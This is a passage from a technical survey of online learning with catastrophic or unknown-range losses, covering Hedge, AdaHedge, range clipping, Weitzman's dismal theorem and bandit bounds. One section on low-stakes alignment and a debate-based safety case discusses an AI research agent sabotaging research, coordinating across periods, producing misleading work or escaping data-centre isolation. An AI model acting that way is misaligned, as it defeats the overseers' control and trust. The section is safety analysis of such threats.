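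With a fixed $M$, a single catastrophe's contribution to the average loss vanishes in the long run. One could instead let $M$ grow with the horizon, for instance by setting $M=T$, so that one catastrophe always adds 1 to the average loss. But the Hedge bound then grows like $T^{3/2}$ and the bound on average regret like $\sqrt T$, which makes the guarantee vacuous. For the two policies over a million rounds, the bound on average regret is 589 per round, although their expected losses differ by only 0.9.

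Spreading a loss over more rounds lowers the average only if the loss doesn't recur. B's expected number of catastrophes grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so its average loss stays at $M/1{,}000{,}000$. The average doesn't reflect B's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, which is about 1 in 22,000 over ten million rounds.

### Reasons for a finite loss

The most general argument for a finite $M$ comes from expected utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy a few axioms ranks those gambles by expected utility. Under one of these axioms, continuity, someone who prefers $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$ must consider some gamble between $x$ and $z$, with the probability of each strictly between 0 and 1, exactly as good as $y$.

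Let $x$ be a day with no loss, $y$ a loss of 0.1 and $z$ a catastrophe. If a person is indifferent between losing 0.1 for certain and facing a catastrophe with probability $p$, then the catastrophe's loss is $M=0.1/p$. $M$ is 100,000 if $p$ is one in a million, and 100 million if $p$ is one in a billion. $M$ would be infinite only if the person would accept no chance of a catastrophe, however small, to avoid losing 0.1. The axiom doesn't determine $p$.

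People accept small risks of death for modest benefits. Ambulance crews drive fast to patients with broken wrists. Economists summarise such choices as the "value of a statistical life", the amount people want for accepting a small risk, divided by the risk. Someone who wants 1 per cent more consumption to accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of death values a statistical life at a hundred times their consumption. Weitzman (2009) uses this multiple as a rough figure in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*.

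An infinite loss also makes decisions impossible or absurd. If every procedure has some chance of killing a patient, all of them have infinite expected loss, and the service has no reason to prefer a risk of one in a billion to one in ten. If only one option is free of the risk, the service must choose it, however bad it is in other respects. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, imagines spending $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might hit the Earth. If the loss were infinite, people would have to pay even if the probability of impact were $10^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. He observes that societies tolerate tiny probabilities of disaster when prevention is ruinously expensive.

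These arguments show that $M$ should be finite for small risks, but not that the same $M$ applies to large ones, and in Weitzman's own formula it doesn't. He gives death a utility of 0 and survival with consumption $C$ a utility of $1/D-1/C$, where $D$ is a starvation level. If current consumption is 1 and the value of a statistical life is 100, $D$ is about 0.01. A person would then need about 1 per cent more consumption to accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, and about double their consumption to accept a 0.5 per cent risk. Above about 1 per cent, no amount is enough, because surviving at current consumption has a utility of 100 and infinite consumption would raise it only to 101.

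Whether a price based on small risks can be used for policy B therefore depends on how much risk each person bears. Suppose the hundred services look after ten million people and a catastrophe kills one person. Over the million rounds, each person's risk is about 1 in 10 million, and the everyday price is reasonable. If a catastrophe were just as likely in each round but killed all ten million, each person's risk would be 63 per cent.

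Someone who rejects the continuity axiom could rank policies by their chance of catastrophe first and use routine losses only to break ties. This ranking is consistent, but it would choose A even if B's risk were $10^{-100}$, so it has the same problem as the infinite loss. The service could avoid this by accepting any policy with at most a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe over the whole horizon, then choosing the one with the lowest routine losses. B meets that limit over 10,000 rounds but not over a million. This rule doesn't need $M$, but it requires the service to know the probability of failure, which regret bounds were supposed to make unnecessary.

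### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Climate economists have argued for years about how much a conclusion can depend on the largest loss a model allows. Weitzman's model has two periods, the present and a time about two centuries from now. Present consumption is 1, and future consumption, after climate damage, is $e^Y$ for a random $Y$. He asks how much people should give up now for one more guaranteed unit of consumption in the future.

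An additional unit is worth more to people who have less. If future consumption is $C$, the unit is worth $C^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ measures aversion to risk. With $\alpha=2$, a typical value, it is worth 10,000 times as much to people who have 1 per cent of today's consumption. The amount people should be willing to pay is, apart from a discount for time,

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}e^{-\alpha y}f(y)\,dy,$$

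where $f$ is the probability density of $Y$.

If $Y$ has a normal distribution whose spread is known, extreme disasters are so unlikely that the integral is finite. In practice, people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. Averaging over the spreads that fit the data turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution. The two are almost alike in the middle, but far out in the tail the Student-t probabilities fall only as a power of $|y|$, while the value of another unit of consumption rises exponentially. The integral is therefore infinite for any finite number of observations.

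To get a usable answer, Weitzman assumes that consumption can't fall below the starvation level $D$. He derives $D$ from a parameter like the value of a statistical life, but for civilisation or life on Earth. If this parameter is 100, $D$ is about 0.01, and if it is 1,000, $D$ is about 0.001. By the dismal theorem, the willingness to pay grows without limit as the parameter does. With $\alpha=2$, a one-in-a-thousand chance of consumption falling to $D$ adds 10 to the integral when $D$ is 0.01 and 1,000 when $D$ is 0.001. Weitzman concludes that removing the infinity leaves a number that "depends nonrobustly upon artificial constraints".

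A formula for damages can also contain a hidden cap. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, examines the damage formula in DICE, Nordhaus's climate model. The formula gives a loss of only 19 per cent of world output at 10°C of warming, though Nordhaus never intended it for temperatures that high. A loss of that size in two hundred years is equivalent to growth of 1.9 instead of 2 per cent a year until then. With damages this mild, extreme warming would matter little at any plausible probability.

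Nordhaus replied that the theorem needs special conditions. In his simplified version, the probability density of consumption near zero behaves like $c^k$, and utility behaves like $-c^{1-\alpha}$. Expected utility is finite exactly when $k+2-\alpha>0$. With $\alpha=2.5$ and $k=1.5$ it is finite, and with $\alpha=3.5$ and $k=1$ it is infinite, although both distributions have fat tails. He also found that the distribution of past collapses in consumption does not appear to have a fat enough tail for the theorem to apply. If no policy can prevent the worst outcomes, they are irrelevant to the choice of policy, however bad they are.

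Pindyck argues in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* that the value of another unit of consumption must have an upper limit. With such a limit, fat tails no longer imply that society should sacrifice nearly all its output to reduce emissions. Depending on the limit, a thin-tailed distribution can justify spending more than a fat-tailed one.

Weitzman's own figures show how this can happen. For greenhouse gases at 700 parts per million, he compares a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution that assign similar probabilities to moderate warming.

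| | Fat tail | Thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least 5°C | 25% | 29% |
| Chance of at least 10°C | 3.2% | 0.1% |

The cap on losses determines which distribution has the higher expected loss. The thin-tailed distribution does if all warming above 5°C counts as equally bad, but the fat-tailed one does if warming of 10°C or more is over 2.3 times as bad as warming between 5°C and 10°C.

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, finds most objections to the theorem unconvincing but accepts those about the utility function. Nordhaus had complained that the theorem contains no policies, and Millner extends it to the choice of a policy. He then tries a utility function that stays finite at zero consumption, with a parameter $\nu$ that controls how bad zero consumption is. With a fat-tailed distribution, the willingness to pay changes by a factor of about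 $10^8$ as $\nu$ goes from 0.001 to 1. Above 1 it hardly changes, so the exact value of $\nu$ is unimportant there, but one first has to justify choosing a value in that range.

Millner also cites the economist Graciela Chichilnisky's theorem that, if utility is bounded, altering the outcomes of sufficiently improbable events doesn't change a preference for one policy over another. He takes this to settle the matter for choices between policies. But the bound determines how improbable those events must be, so choosing $M$ also means choosing which risks to disregard. In the ambulance example, a catastrophe with a probability below $0.1/M$ per round can never justify choosing policy A. With $M$ at 100,000, the service disregards anything rarer than one in a million, and with $M$ at 100 million, anything rarer than one in a billion.

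The philosopher Corey Dethier similarly thinks that Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree less about the evidence or the theory than about which possibilities economists should consider when they give advice.

Nordhaus's appeal to what people already pay doesn't fully settle the size of $M$ either. Millner shows that when a catastrophe strikes everyone at once, total welfare can be infinitely negative even if each person's utility is bounded. This happens when the population includes a few extremely risk-averse people, whom a survey or a spending decision could easily miss. The example assumes no limit to how risk-averse people can be, which is open to doubt. Still, it shows that averaging what individuals would pay isn't the same as valuing a shared disaster.

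### Clipped rewards in game-playing agents

Clipping rewards was once standard in deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error. DQN, the program DeepMind trained to play Atari games in 2013, replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. Scores vary widely between games, and clipping let the developers use the same learning rate for all of them. But it also removed the difference between large and small rewards. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200, but both counted as 1.

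DeepMind's researchers later found ways to do without clipping. Pop-Art, introduced in 2016, keeps a running estimate of the scale of the rewards and divides by it, adjusting the network so that a change of scale doesn't disturb what it has already learned. In 2018 another of their systems compressed its estimates of future reward with a function close to a square root and reversed the compression to recover the original values. This leaves the best strategy unchanged in a game without chance, but may change it when outcomes are random, because the average of the compressed values isn't the same as the compressed value of the average. MuZero, which learned chess and Go as well as Atari games, used a similar compression.

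Clipping did little harm in Atari because losing a game has no consequences outside it, and the program can start again.

### Low-stakes alignment

In research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as their developers intend, some authors state the bounded-loss assumption explicitly and restrict their claims to cases where it holds. In *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions" and proposes solving this case first. Because a few bad decisions matter little in such a situation, developers can train a system on the decisions it actually faces, correct its mistakes by retraining, and concentrate on finding the right objective.

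His formal definition has two quantities. The first, $\rho$, is the most that one decision can change expected utility, assuming that the system behaves well from then on. The second, $k$, is the delay between a decision and the point at which the system has learned from it. The goal is for total utility to be within order

$$\rho k\sqrt T$$

of what an aligned system would have achieved. Here $\rho$ plays the part of $M$, but it includes all the later consequences of a decision, which ordinary regret leaves out.

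Suppose one decision can destroy at most a millionth of everything at stake, retraining takes 100 decisions, and the system makes 10,000 decisions. Ignoring the constant in the bound, the shortfall is at most $10^{-6}\times100\times100$, or 1 per cent of the total. If one decision can destroy everything, the bound is 10,000 times the total, which is too large to be informative. Christiano states this restriction and describes catastrophes as a separate part of the alignment problem.

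He adds that the shortfall is "eventually small" as the system keeps running, because it grows more slowly than $T$. That holds if the value at stake grows with the number of decisions, as a factory's output does. If what is at stake is fixed, such as the lives of a city's current residents, the shortfall becomes a larger share of it the longer the system runs. In the example, a million decisions raise that share from 1 to 10 per cent.

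A series of low-stakes decisions can still end very badly. Christiano gives the example of a world in which any large change takes thousands of small steps, and people can't understand what the AI is doing at any of them. The regret bound rules out a bad outcome there only if the training objective captures the harm in each step. The proof also covers only convex losses, roughly those without false minima, though Christiano offers reasons to expect something similar for neural networks.

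In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) build the assumption into a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe in a particular setting. Their system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It is trained using debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge rewards the more convincing one. If several assumptions hold, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases, and continued training keeps the error rate within that limit during use.

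This leaves some errors, and the authors assume that each could be the worst one possible, so they have to show that a few errors can't cause a disaster. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and then sends out something like a research paper. Repeated debates check the paper, and the developers reset the data centre. Sabotaging the research would require at least $Z$ bad actions, and the authors argue that the agent can't take that many in one period.

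With 1,000 actions, an error rate of 0.1 per cent and independent errors, the chance of at least one error is 63 per cent. The chance of at least five is 0.4 per cent, and the chance of at least ten is about one in ten million. The argument is therefore strong if $Z$ is ten but worthless if $Z$ is one. The argument is also weaker if errors come in bursts, since an agent can have a low average error rate and still make many errors in one period. Buhl and colleagues list other ways the argument could fail, including coordination between periods and research that is misleading without being false.

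In a footnote they restate the claim as a regret bound of order

$$\rho k\sqrt T+\rho\,\varepsilon' T,$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is the error rate that remains after training. The second term grows in proportion to $T$, so average regret levels off at about $\rho\varepsilon'$ instead of going to zero. Running longer can't make up for an imperfect training signal, and only a smaller $\rho$ or a smaller $\varepsilon'$ reduces the loss per decision. The authors state that the argument fails in high-stakes settings and that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not be low-stakes.

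Their $\rho$ differs from the loss assigned to a death in the ambulance example because the data centre's isolation is meant to keep $\rho$ small, and engineers can test that isolation. If the agent finds a way out, the true $\rho$ is larger than the assumed one, and the bound no longer applies.

### When a finite loss supports a safety claim

A claim about total loss needs an $M$ at least as large as any loss that can occur, in the same units as the claim. It also needs a stated horizon, because a sublinear bound allows any fixed loss if the run is long enough. Those who bear the losses must be able to absorb the full loss the bound allows and continue.

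A claim about the probability of catastrophe needs a finite $M$ and a bound $L$ on the learner's expected total loss that doesn't grow in proportion to $M$. If losses are never negative and a catastrophe adds a loss of $M$, the probability of catastrophe is at most $L/M$. Policy A loses 100,000 over a million rounds, so if $M$ is 100 million, that total alone limits its probability of catastrophe to 0.1 per cent. The worst-case bound for Hedge grows in proportion to $M$, so it can't be used this way.

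Where $M$ is a price rather than a physical limit, it should be based on choices about risks of similar size that fall on people in a similar way. A price based on one-in-a-million risks to individuals doesn't apply to a 63 per cent risk that everyone shares. The conclusion should also be the same for every value of $M$ that informed people could defend. If they would accept any value from 10,000 to 10 million for the ambulance service, expected loss can't decide between A and B. If they agree that $M$ is at least a million, expected loss favours A, and the service can keep the spare ambulance without settling on an exact figure.

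## Algorithms that learn the loss range as they go

A service that has never seen its tenth procedure fail doesn't know how large the loss could be, so it has no ceiling $M$ to use in setting the learning rate. Orabona and Pál (2016) point out in *Scale-Free Online Learning* that if a learner commits to a ceiling, an adversary can make its regret arbitrarily large by exceeding that ceiling. Range-adaptive algorithms instead set their learning rate from the losses they have already seen. Their regret bounds are almost as good as the bound for a learner that knows $M$, except that $M is now the largest loss that occurs during the run.

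### Doubling the estimate

The simplest method is to run Hedge with an estimate of the loss range. When a loss exceeds the estimate, the learner doubles the estimate until it covers the loss, then restarts Hedge with equal shares. Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz (2007), in *Improved Second-Order Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice*, note that this "doubling trick" raises the regret bound by only a constant factor.

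Suppose the learner's estimate of the loss range starts at 1, and a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000 makes it raise the estimate to 1,024. The regret is at most 107 before the catastrophe, 1,000 in that round and about 110,000 afterwards. The total is about 111,000, compared with 107,000 for a learner that knew $M$ from the start. The method does worst when the range grows in small steps. The estimates 1, 2, 4 and so on then add up to less than twice the last one, which is itself less than $2M$, so the bound is about four times as large as for a learner that knew $M$.

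However, a restart erases everything the algorithm has learned. If the tenth procedure kills a patient and triggers a restart, that procedure has a 10 per cent share again the next morning. In *Scale-Free Algorithms for Online Linear Optimization*, Orabona and Pál (2015) dismiss doubling tricks as attempts to "fix poorly designed algorithms rather than directly solving the problem".

### Bounds based on squared losses

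A bound proportional to $M\sqrt T$ is as large as if every round had the largest loss, $M$, even if that loss occurs only once. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues replace $M^2T$ under the square root with a sum of squared losses, so a single very large loss is counted only once. They call the result a second-order bound.

Their algorithm, prod, multiplies an option's weight by $1-\eta\ell$ after a loss of $\ell$, where Hedge would multiply it by $e^{-\eta\ell}$. If $\eta\le 1/(2M)$, the regret against option $k$ is at most

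$$\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\eta\,Q_k,$$

where $Q_k$ is the sum of that option's squared losses. With the best choice of $\eta$, this gives a bound equal to the larger of $2\sqrt{Q_k\ln K}$ and $4M\ln K$. If the comparator loses at most 1 a day and never has a catastrophe, $Q_k$ is at most 10,000 and the first quantity is 303. With $M=1{,}000$ the second is 9,210, or about nine catastrophes, where the ordinary Hedge bound allows 107.

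Prod still needs a ceiling, because a loss above $1/\eta$ would make a weight negative. One way to remove this requirement is to restart prod whenever the range grows. Another is to use Hedge without restarts, with a learning rate that falls over time. This rate depends on the largest range so far and on $V$, the sum over all rounds of the variance of the losses under the learner's shares. A catastrophic loss of $M$ on an option with share $p$, in a round where the others lose nothing, adds $p(1-p)M^2$ to $V$, so it has little effect on the part of the bound that depends on $V$ if the learner hardly uses that option.

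### AdaHedge

AdaHedge, the algorithm of de Rooij and colleagues, refines this second method. In the proof of Hedge's bound, Hoeffding's lemma limits the difference between the learner's expected loss and a quantity that depends on how much the weights shrink. This difference is the mixability gap:

$$\delta_t=\hat\ell_t+\frac{1}{\eta_t}\ln\sum_i p_t(i)\,e^{-\eta_t\ell_t(i)} .$$

The lemma guarantees that $\delta_t$ is at most $\eta_tM^2/8$. But the learner doesn't need the lemma to find the gap, because it can compute $\delta_t$ from the losses it has just seen. AdaHedge adds up the gaps and sets

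$$\eta_{t+1}=\frac{\ln K}{\delta_1+\cdots+\delta_t}.$$

The algorithm sets the learning rate $\eta$ so that the two parts of the regret bound are always equal: $\ln K/\eta$, which comes from not knowing which option is best, and the sum of the gaps so far. Since the learning rate never rises, the regret is at most twice the total gap. The first version, in *Adaptive Hedge* (2011), ran Hedge in blocks, keeping the learning rate fixed in each block until the accumulated gap reached a limit.

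For losses in a range of width $M$, AdaHedge's regret is at most $2\sqrt{V\ln K}+M(\tfrac43\ln K+2)$. Because $V$ is at most $M^2T/4$, this bound is at most $157M$ in the example, about one and a half times the bound for a learner that knows $M$. Each bound in the table is at most the sum of a main term and an extra term proportional to the largest loss.

| Algorithm | Needs in advance | Main term | Extra term with ten options |
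|---|---|---|---|
| Prod | $M$ and a limit $Q$ on the comparator's squared losses | $2\sqrt{Q\ln K}$ | $9.2M$ |
| Prod with restarts for $M$ | The limit $Q$ | $2\sqrt{Q\ln K}$ | $40M$ |
| Hedge with a rate based on $V$ | Nothing | $4\sqrt{V\ln K}$ | $15M$ |
| AdaHedge | Nothing | $2\sqrt{V\ln K}$ | $5.1M$ |

AdaHedge can get stuck at a low learning rate. A few difficult early rounds produce large gaps, which lower the rate and make the shares more equal. More equal shares then produce larger gaps in later rounds, even easy ones. De Rooij and colleagues therefore also propose FlipFlop, which alternates between AdaHedge and follow-the-leader by comparing the gaps each has accumulated. Its regret is within a constant factor of follow-the-leader's, and it keeps AdaHedge's worst-case guarantee up to a constant.

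### Scale-free learning and unlimited decisions

If every loss becomes 100 times larger, AdaHedge's gaps also become 100 times larger and its learning rate becomes 100 times smaller. The weights depend only on the learning rate times the total losses, so they don't change, which makes AdaHedge scale-free. A scale-free algorithm doesn't need to know the range in advance, but some range-adaptive algorithms aren't scale-free, such as a doubling trick that always starts from an estimate of 1. Being scale-free also does not by itself guarantee low regret. Follow-the-leader is scale-free because it has no learning rate, yet even when it chooses between only two options, an adversary can make its regret about half the number of rounds.

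Orabona and Pál extend scale-free learning to decisions other than choosing among $K$ options. They use follow-the-regularised-leader, which picks the decision that minimises the total past loss plus a penalty for extreme decisions. In their version, the penalty is proportional to the square root of the sum of squared past losses. Multiplying all losses by the same positive number multiplies the total loss and the penalty equally, so the algorithm picks the same decision.

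Suppose a trader can take a position $w$ of any size, positive or negative, and loses $\ell_tw$ in round $t$. With the penalty based on $w^2/2$, the rule is

$$w_t=-\frac{\ell_1+\cdots+\ell_{t-1}}{\sqrt{\ell_1^2+\cdots+\ell_{t-1}^2}} .$$

The regret against a fixed position $u$ is at most

$$\Bigl(\frac{u^2}{2}+2.75\Bigr)\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t^2}\;+\;3.5\,\min\bigl\{\sqrt{T-1},\,D\bigr\}\,\max_t|\ell_t| ,$$

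where $D$ is the distance between the largest and smallest positions allowed, which is infinite if there is no limit. With a largest loss of 1,000 per unit over 10,000 rounds, the last term is 7,000 if positions must lie between −1 and 1, and 350,000 if they are unlimited. The difference reflects a real danger. If each unit earns 1 in every one of the first 9,999 rounds, the rule builds up a position of almost 100. A loss of 1,000 per unit in the last round then costs the trader nearly 100,000.

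### Range clipping

A more general method converts almost any algorithm that needs to know the loss range into one that doesn't. *Artificial Constraints and Lipschitz Hints for Unconstrained Online Learning* (Cutkosky, 2019) caps each loss at the largest size seen in earlier rounds before passing it to the algorithm. Unlike a fixed cap, this one rises after each new record, and the final bound covers the true losses.

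For a choice among options with nonnegative losses, let $B_t$ be the largest loss of any option up to round $t$, with $B_0=0$. When a loss in round $t$ exceeds $B_{t-1}$, the learner multiplies all the losses in that round by $B_{t-1}/B_t$ before passing them to Hedge. The losses passed to Hedge therefore never exceed $B_{t-1}$, which is known before the round's choice. The learner can set Hedge's learning rate to $0.043/B_{t-1}$, the value that suits this range in the example, and Hedge's regret on the scaled losses is at most $107M$.

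The learner pays the true losses, however. The difference in round $t$ is at most $B_t-B_{t-1}$, because its expected loss in that round is at most $B_t$. Adding up the differences gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat\ell_t\Bigl(1-\frac{B_{t-1}}{B_t}\Bigr)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}(B_t-B_{t-1})\;=\;B_T .$$

The intermediate records cancel and only the largest loss remains. If the successive records are 1, 60, 1,000 and 50,000, clipping adds at most 1 + 59 + 940 + 49,000, or 50,000, to the regret. The comparator's true total is at least as large as its clipped total, so using the true total does not increase the regret. The bound in the example is therefore $108M$, less than 1 per cent above the bound for a known range.

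Despite this good bound, the learner gets little information from the first catastrophe. If the largest loss so far is 1, Hedge receives a catastrophe of a million as a loss of 1, the same as a bad routine day. The learning rate then falls by a factor of a million and the shares become nearly equal, with about 10 per cent going to the option that just failed. An alternative that Moulin and colleagues attribute to Orseau and Hutter ignores some losses entirely, because a learner might never recover from too extreme an update. Ignoring an extreme loss is sensible if it was a fluke, but less so if it showed that the option is dangerous.

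Cutkosky developed clipping for decisions of unlimited size. His algorithm bets a fraction of its accumulated wealth in each round, and if it is given a ceiling on the coming loss, it can limit the bet so that it never loses more than half its wealth. A loss of more than twice the supposed ceiling can wipe out all of the wealth. Clipping keeps such a loss out of the algorithm's calculations, but the learner still incurs it, which can add up to the largest loss times the largest decision to the regret. Cutkosky therefore limits the size of the decisions, which adds regret of order $M|u|^3$, where $u$ is the comparator's decision. Over 10,000 rounds, this is about the same size as the usual $M|u|\sqrt T$ when $u$ is 10, and four times as large when $u$ is 20.

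Mhammedi and Koolen later proved that a learner that knows neither $M$ nor the size of $u$ can't avoid the cubic term while keeping the usual dependence on $T$. Mayo, Hadiji and van Erven (2022) show in *Scale-free Unconstrained Online Learning for Curved Losses* that this penalty disappears in common prediction problems, including least-squares and logistic regression. In those problems the learner sees the data behind each loss, which gives it more information than the size of the loss alone.

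### A catastrophe in the last round

No algorithm can get rid of the dependence on the largest loss in the worst case. Suppose there are two options, and neither has any loss in the first $T-1$ rounds. In the last round, a fair coin decides which of them has a loss of $M$. The learner has to choose its shares, $p$ and $1-p$, before the toss, so its expected loss is

$$\tfrac12\,pM+\tfrac12\,(1-p)M=\tfrac12M .$$

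The other option has a total loss of zero, so the expected regret is $M/2$ for every learner. At least one outcome of the toss therefore gives the learner a regret of $M/2$ or more. With ten options, an adversary that makes all but one of them fail in the last round raises the regret to $0.9M$.

The argument works for every $T$, so a long safe history doesn't help. It also works if the learner knows $M$, but then its worst case can be stated in advance. If the learner doesn't know $M$, no number fixed before the run can be a valid regret bound, since an adversary can choose an $M$ more than twice that number.

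Orabona and Pál prove a more general lower bound, proportional to the square root of the sum of squared losses. If only one loss is nonzero, that square root equals the size of that loss. Moulin and colleagues remove the separate largest-loss term for random losses whose average square is bounded. Their bound still grows with $M$ when a loss of $M$ is certain to occur, because the average square is then at least of order $M^2$.

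### Counting in cents or in lives

A scale-free learner makes the same choices when every loss is multiplied by the same positive number, so it is no more careful when its losses are in lives than when they are in cents.

Suppose the tenth procedure has no loss on ordinary days and the other nine lose 0.5 each. By the fifth day, AdaHedge gives the tenth procedure a share of more than 99 per cent. On day 1,000 the tenth procedure causes a catastrophe with a loss of a million, and AdaHedge is almost certain to be using it. Hedge with $M$ set to a million would still give that procedure a share of only about 10 per cent. Knowing the range lowers the risk here, but only by making the learner too slow to favour any option.

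The regret bound also jumps without warning. Through day 999, twice the total mixability gap is 1.2, which correctly bounds the regret up to then. On day 1,000, it is 2 million. The service could have stated the general guarantee of $157M$ from the beginning, but it could not have calculated its value. Jacobsen and Cutkosky point out that such adaptive guarantees also assume a finite ceiling, even if its value is unknown. Without one, the term for the largest loss can make the guarantee vacuous.

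After the catastrophe, AdaHedge reduces the tenth procedure's share to about 1.1 per cent, or roughly one day in 90. The share would be the same if the catastrophe had been a loss of 1,000 instead of a million, because a larger loss also lowers the learning rate. AdaHedge reacts much more strongly than a restart or range clipping would, but all three react after the first death.

### An unknown range with bandit feedback

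With bandit feedback, the learner can also misjudge the range of the options it seldom uses. Early work assumed a limit on how fast the losses could grow. In 2005 Poland and Hutter gave a bandit algorithm for losses that may increase slowly over time. A year later, Allenberg and colleagues proved that average regret can still go to zero with unbounded losses if the average squared loss doesn't grow too quickly.

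*Adaptation to the Range in K-Armed Bandits* (Hadiji and Stoltz, 2020) assumes only that the losses have some finite range. Its algorithm, AHB, tries each option once and uses the average result as a reference point. It then runs AdaHedge on loss estimates like EXP3's, except that it divides only the difference from the reference point by the chosen option's probability. AHB is scale-free, and its guarantee covers losses an adversary fixes in advance. The bound has the same order as EXP3's, $M\sqrt{KT\ln K}$, but is several times larger in the example.

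To keep the estimates from becoming too large, AHB also chooses an option uniformly at random in a gradually decreasing fraction of rounds. With the setting that gives this bound, it does so in about 1,400 of the 10,000 rounds, so each option gets about 140 uses regardless of its record. An option that fails in one use out of ten would cause about 14 catastrophes in those rounds alone.

In experiments with ten options and 100,000 rounds, Hadiji and Stoltz multiplied all rewards by factors from 0.01 to 10. UCB did about as badly as random choice when its assumed scale was far too large, and its regret also grew linearly when the assumed scale was 100 times too small. AHB did equally well at every scale, and it did better than UCB even when UCB had the correct scale. Rewards in these tests never exceeded about twice the average, so the results give little evidence about rare catastrophes.

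When each option's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution on a known range, UCB has two guarantees. Its regret grows like $\ln T$ in any particular problem, and across all problems with that range it is at most of order $\sqrt T$, up to a logarithmic factor. Hadiji and Stoltz prove that no bandit algorithm can have both guarantees if it isn't given the range. If its regret across all problems is at most the range times $\Phi(T)$, then its regret in any particular problem where some option is worse than the best must grow at least as fast as $T/\Phi(T)$. With $\Phi(T)$ of order $\sqrt T$, regret in each such problem must therefore grow at least as fast as $\sqrt T$. From 10,000 rounds to a million, $\sqrt T$ rises from 100 to 1,000, while $\ln T$ rises only from about 9 to 14.

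The proof takes an option whose average reward is 1 below the best option's and adds a rare jackpot. With a probability of 1 in 1,000, the option now pays 2,000 more than its old average. This raises its average by about 2, which makes it the best option. A learner that tries it 100 times has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the jackpot. To do reasonably well both with and without the jackpot, the learner must keep returning to options that look inferior. A known ceiling on rewards would rule out jackpots large enough to have this effect.

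This difficulty comes only from not knowing the highest possible reward. Knowing the lowest possible reward, which is the worst possible loss, doesn't help. If the learner knows the highest possible reward, regret of order $\ln T$ is achievable again, even if the worst possible loss is unknown, and AHB's bound also holds without the random choices. A hidden catastrophe makes an option worse than it looks, so it gives the learner no reason to return to an option that already looks bad. An ambulance service that knows a day can't go better than zero loss therefore doesn't have to keep trying procedures just in case they have hidden benefits. But it still has no warning when the procedure with the best record is the one with the hidden catastrophe.

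## Heavy-tailed losses when every option's loss is seen

The guarantee of a range-adaptive algorithm depends on the largest loss that occurs. When losses are random and have no maximum, the largest loss keeps growing as the run gets longer, so theorists instead assume a limit on the average size of the losses or the average of their squares.

### Moments in place of a ceiling

The moment of order $s$ of a random loss $\ell$ is the expected value of $|\ell|^s$. A loss is heavy-tailed if it has no maximum and only its low moments are finite. For example, if a wait lasts longer than $x$ hours with probability $x^{-a}$ for every $x\ge1$, its moment of order $s$ is finite exactly when $s<a$.

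| $a$ | Mean wait | Second moment | Length that one wait in 10,000 exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.7 hours | 5 | 40 hours |
| 1.5 | 3 hours | infinite | 464 hours |
| 0.9 | infinite | infinite | 28,000 hours |

Expected regret is finite in the first two rows. The learner fixes its shares before the loss arrives, so its expected loss in a round is the average of the options' mean losses, weighted by those shares. A rare, enormous loss affects this average only through the means. If the second moment is at most $\theta$, every mean is at most $\sqrt\theta$ in absolute value, and any learner's expected regret is at most $2\sqrt\theta\,T$.

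The comparator also changes slightly in this literature, from the option that did best in a particular run to the option with the lowest expected total loss. Theorists call regret against this comparator pseudo-regret.

### When the largest loss dominates

Moulin and colleagues let an adversary choose a new distribution of losses in every round, provided that the second moment of each option's loss, given everything that has happened so far, is at most $\theta$. They then ask how large the supposedly minor term for the largest loss can become. Their example is a loss that equals $\sqrt n$ with probability $1/n$ and is otherwise zero. Its second moment is 1 for every $n$, but the expected maximum of $n$ independent draws is

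$$\sqrt n\,\Bigl(1-\bigl(1-\tfrac1n\bigr)^n\Bigr)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\sqrt n .$$

A run with $K$ options and $T$ rounds contains $n=KT$ losses, so the largest is of order $\sqrt{KT}$. With ten options and 10,000 rounds, $\sqrt n$ is 316. The expected largest loss is between 158 and 316, at about 200, while the main term $\sqrt{\theta T\ln K}$ is 152. With a thousand options and the same number of rounds, the expected largest loss is about 2,000 and the main term is 263.

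Moulin and colleagues sketch an argument that this weakness is in the algorithms and not just in the proofs. Algorithms related to Hedge keep their learning rate below about $1/H$, where $H$ is the largest loss. Suppose one of ten options loses nothing and the other nine lose 1 per round, apart from rare spikes of 316. At a rate of $1/316$, the algorithm loses about $316\ln10$, or 728, while shifting its weight to the good option. A rate of 0.011, which suits the typical size of these losses, would reduce this loss to about 215. But spikes can also be gains, and at that rate a single gain of 316 would multiply an option's weight by about 30.

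### Skipping the spikes

Their two algorithms, LoOT-Free OMD and LoOT-Free FTRL (for "lower-order-term-free"), use the faster rate and protect the weights from spikes. Both work with the difference between the learner's loss and each option's loss, and both combine three devices.

A "multi-scale regularizer" gives each option its own learning rate, inversely proportional to the square root of a running sum of squared differences. The sum is either the option's own or an average weighted by the learner's shares, whichever is larger. A spike on a rarely used option therefore does little to slow learning on the others.

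The algorithms also clip each option's differences separately. If a difference $r$ satisfies $|r|>1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the option's learning rate, they replace it with zero and so skip that option's update. In that case $|r|<\eta r^2$, so ignoring the difference adds at most $\eta r^2$ to the regret, and the regret bound already contains terms of that kind. LoOT-Free FTRL, which recomputes its shares from the whole history, also shrinks the remaining differences slightly, much as range clipping does.

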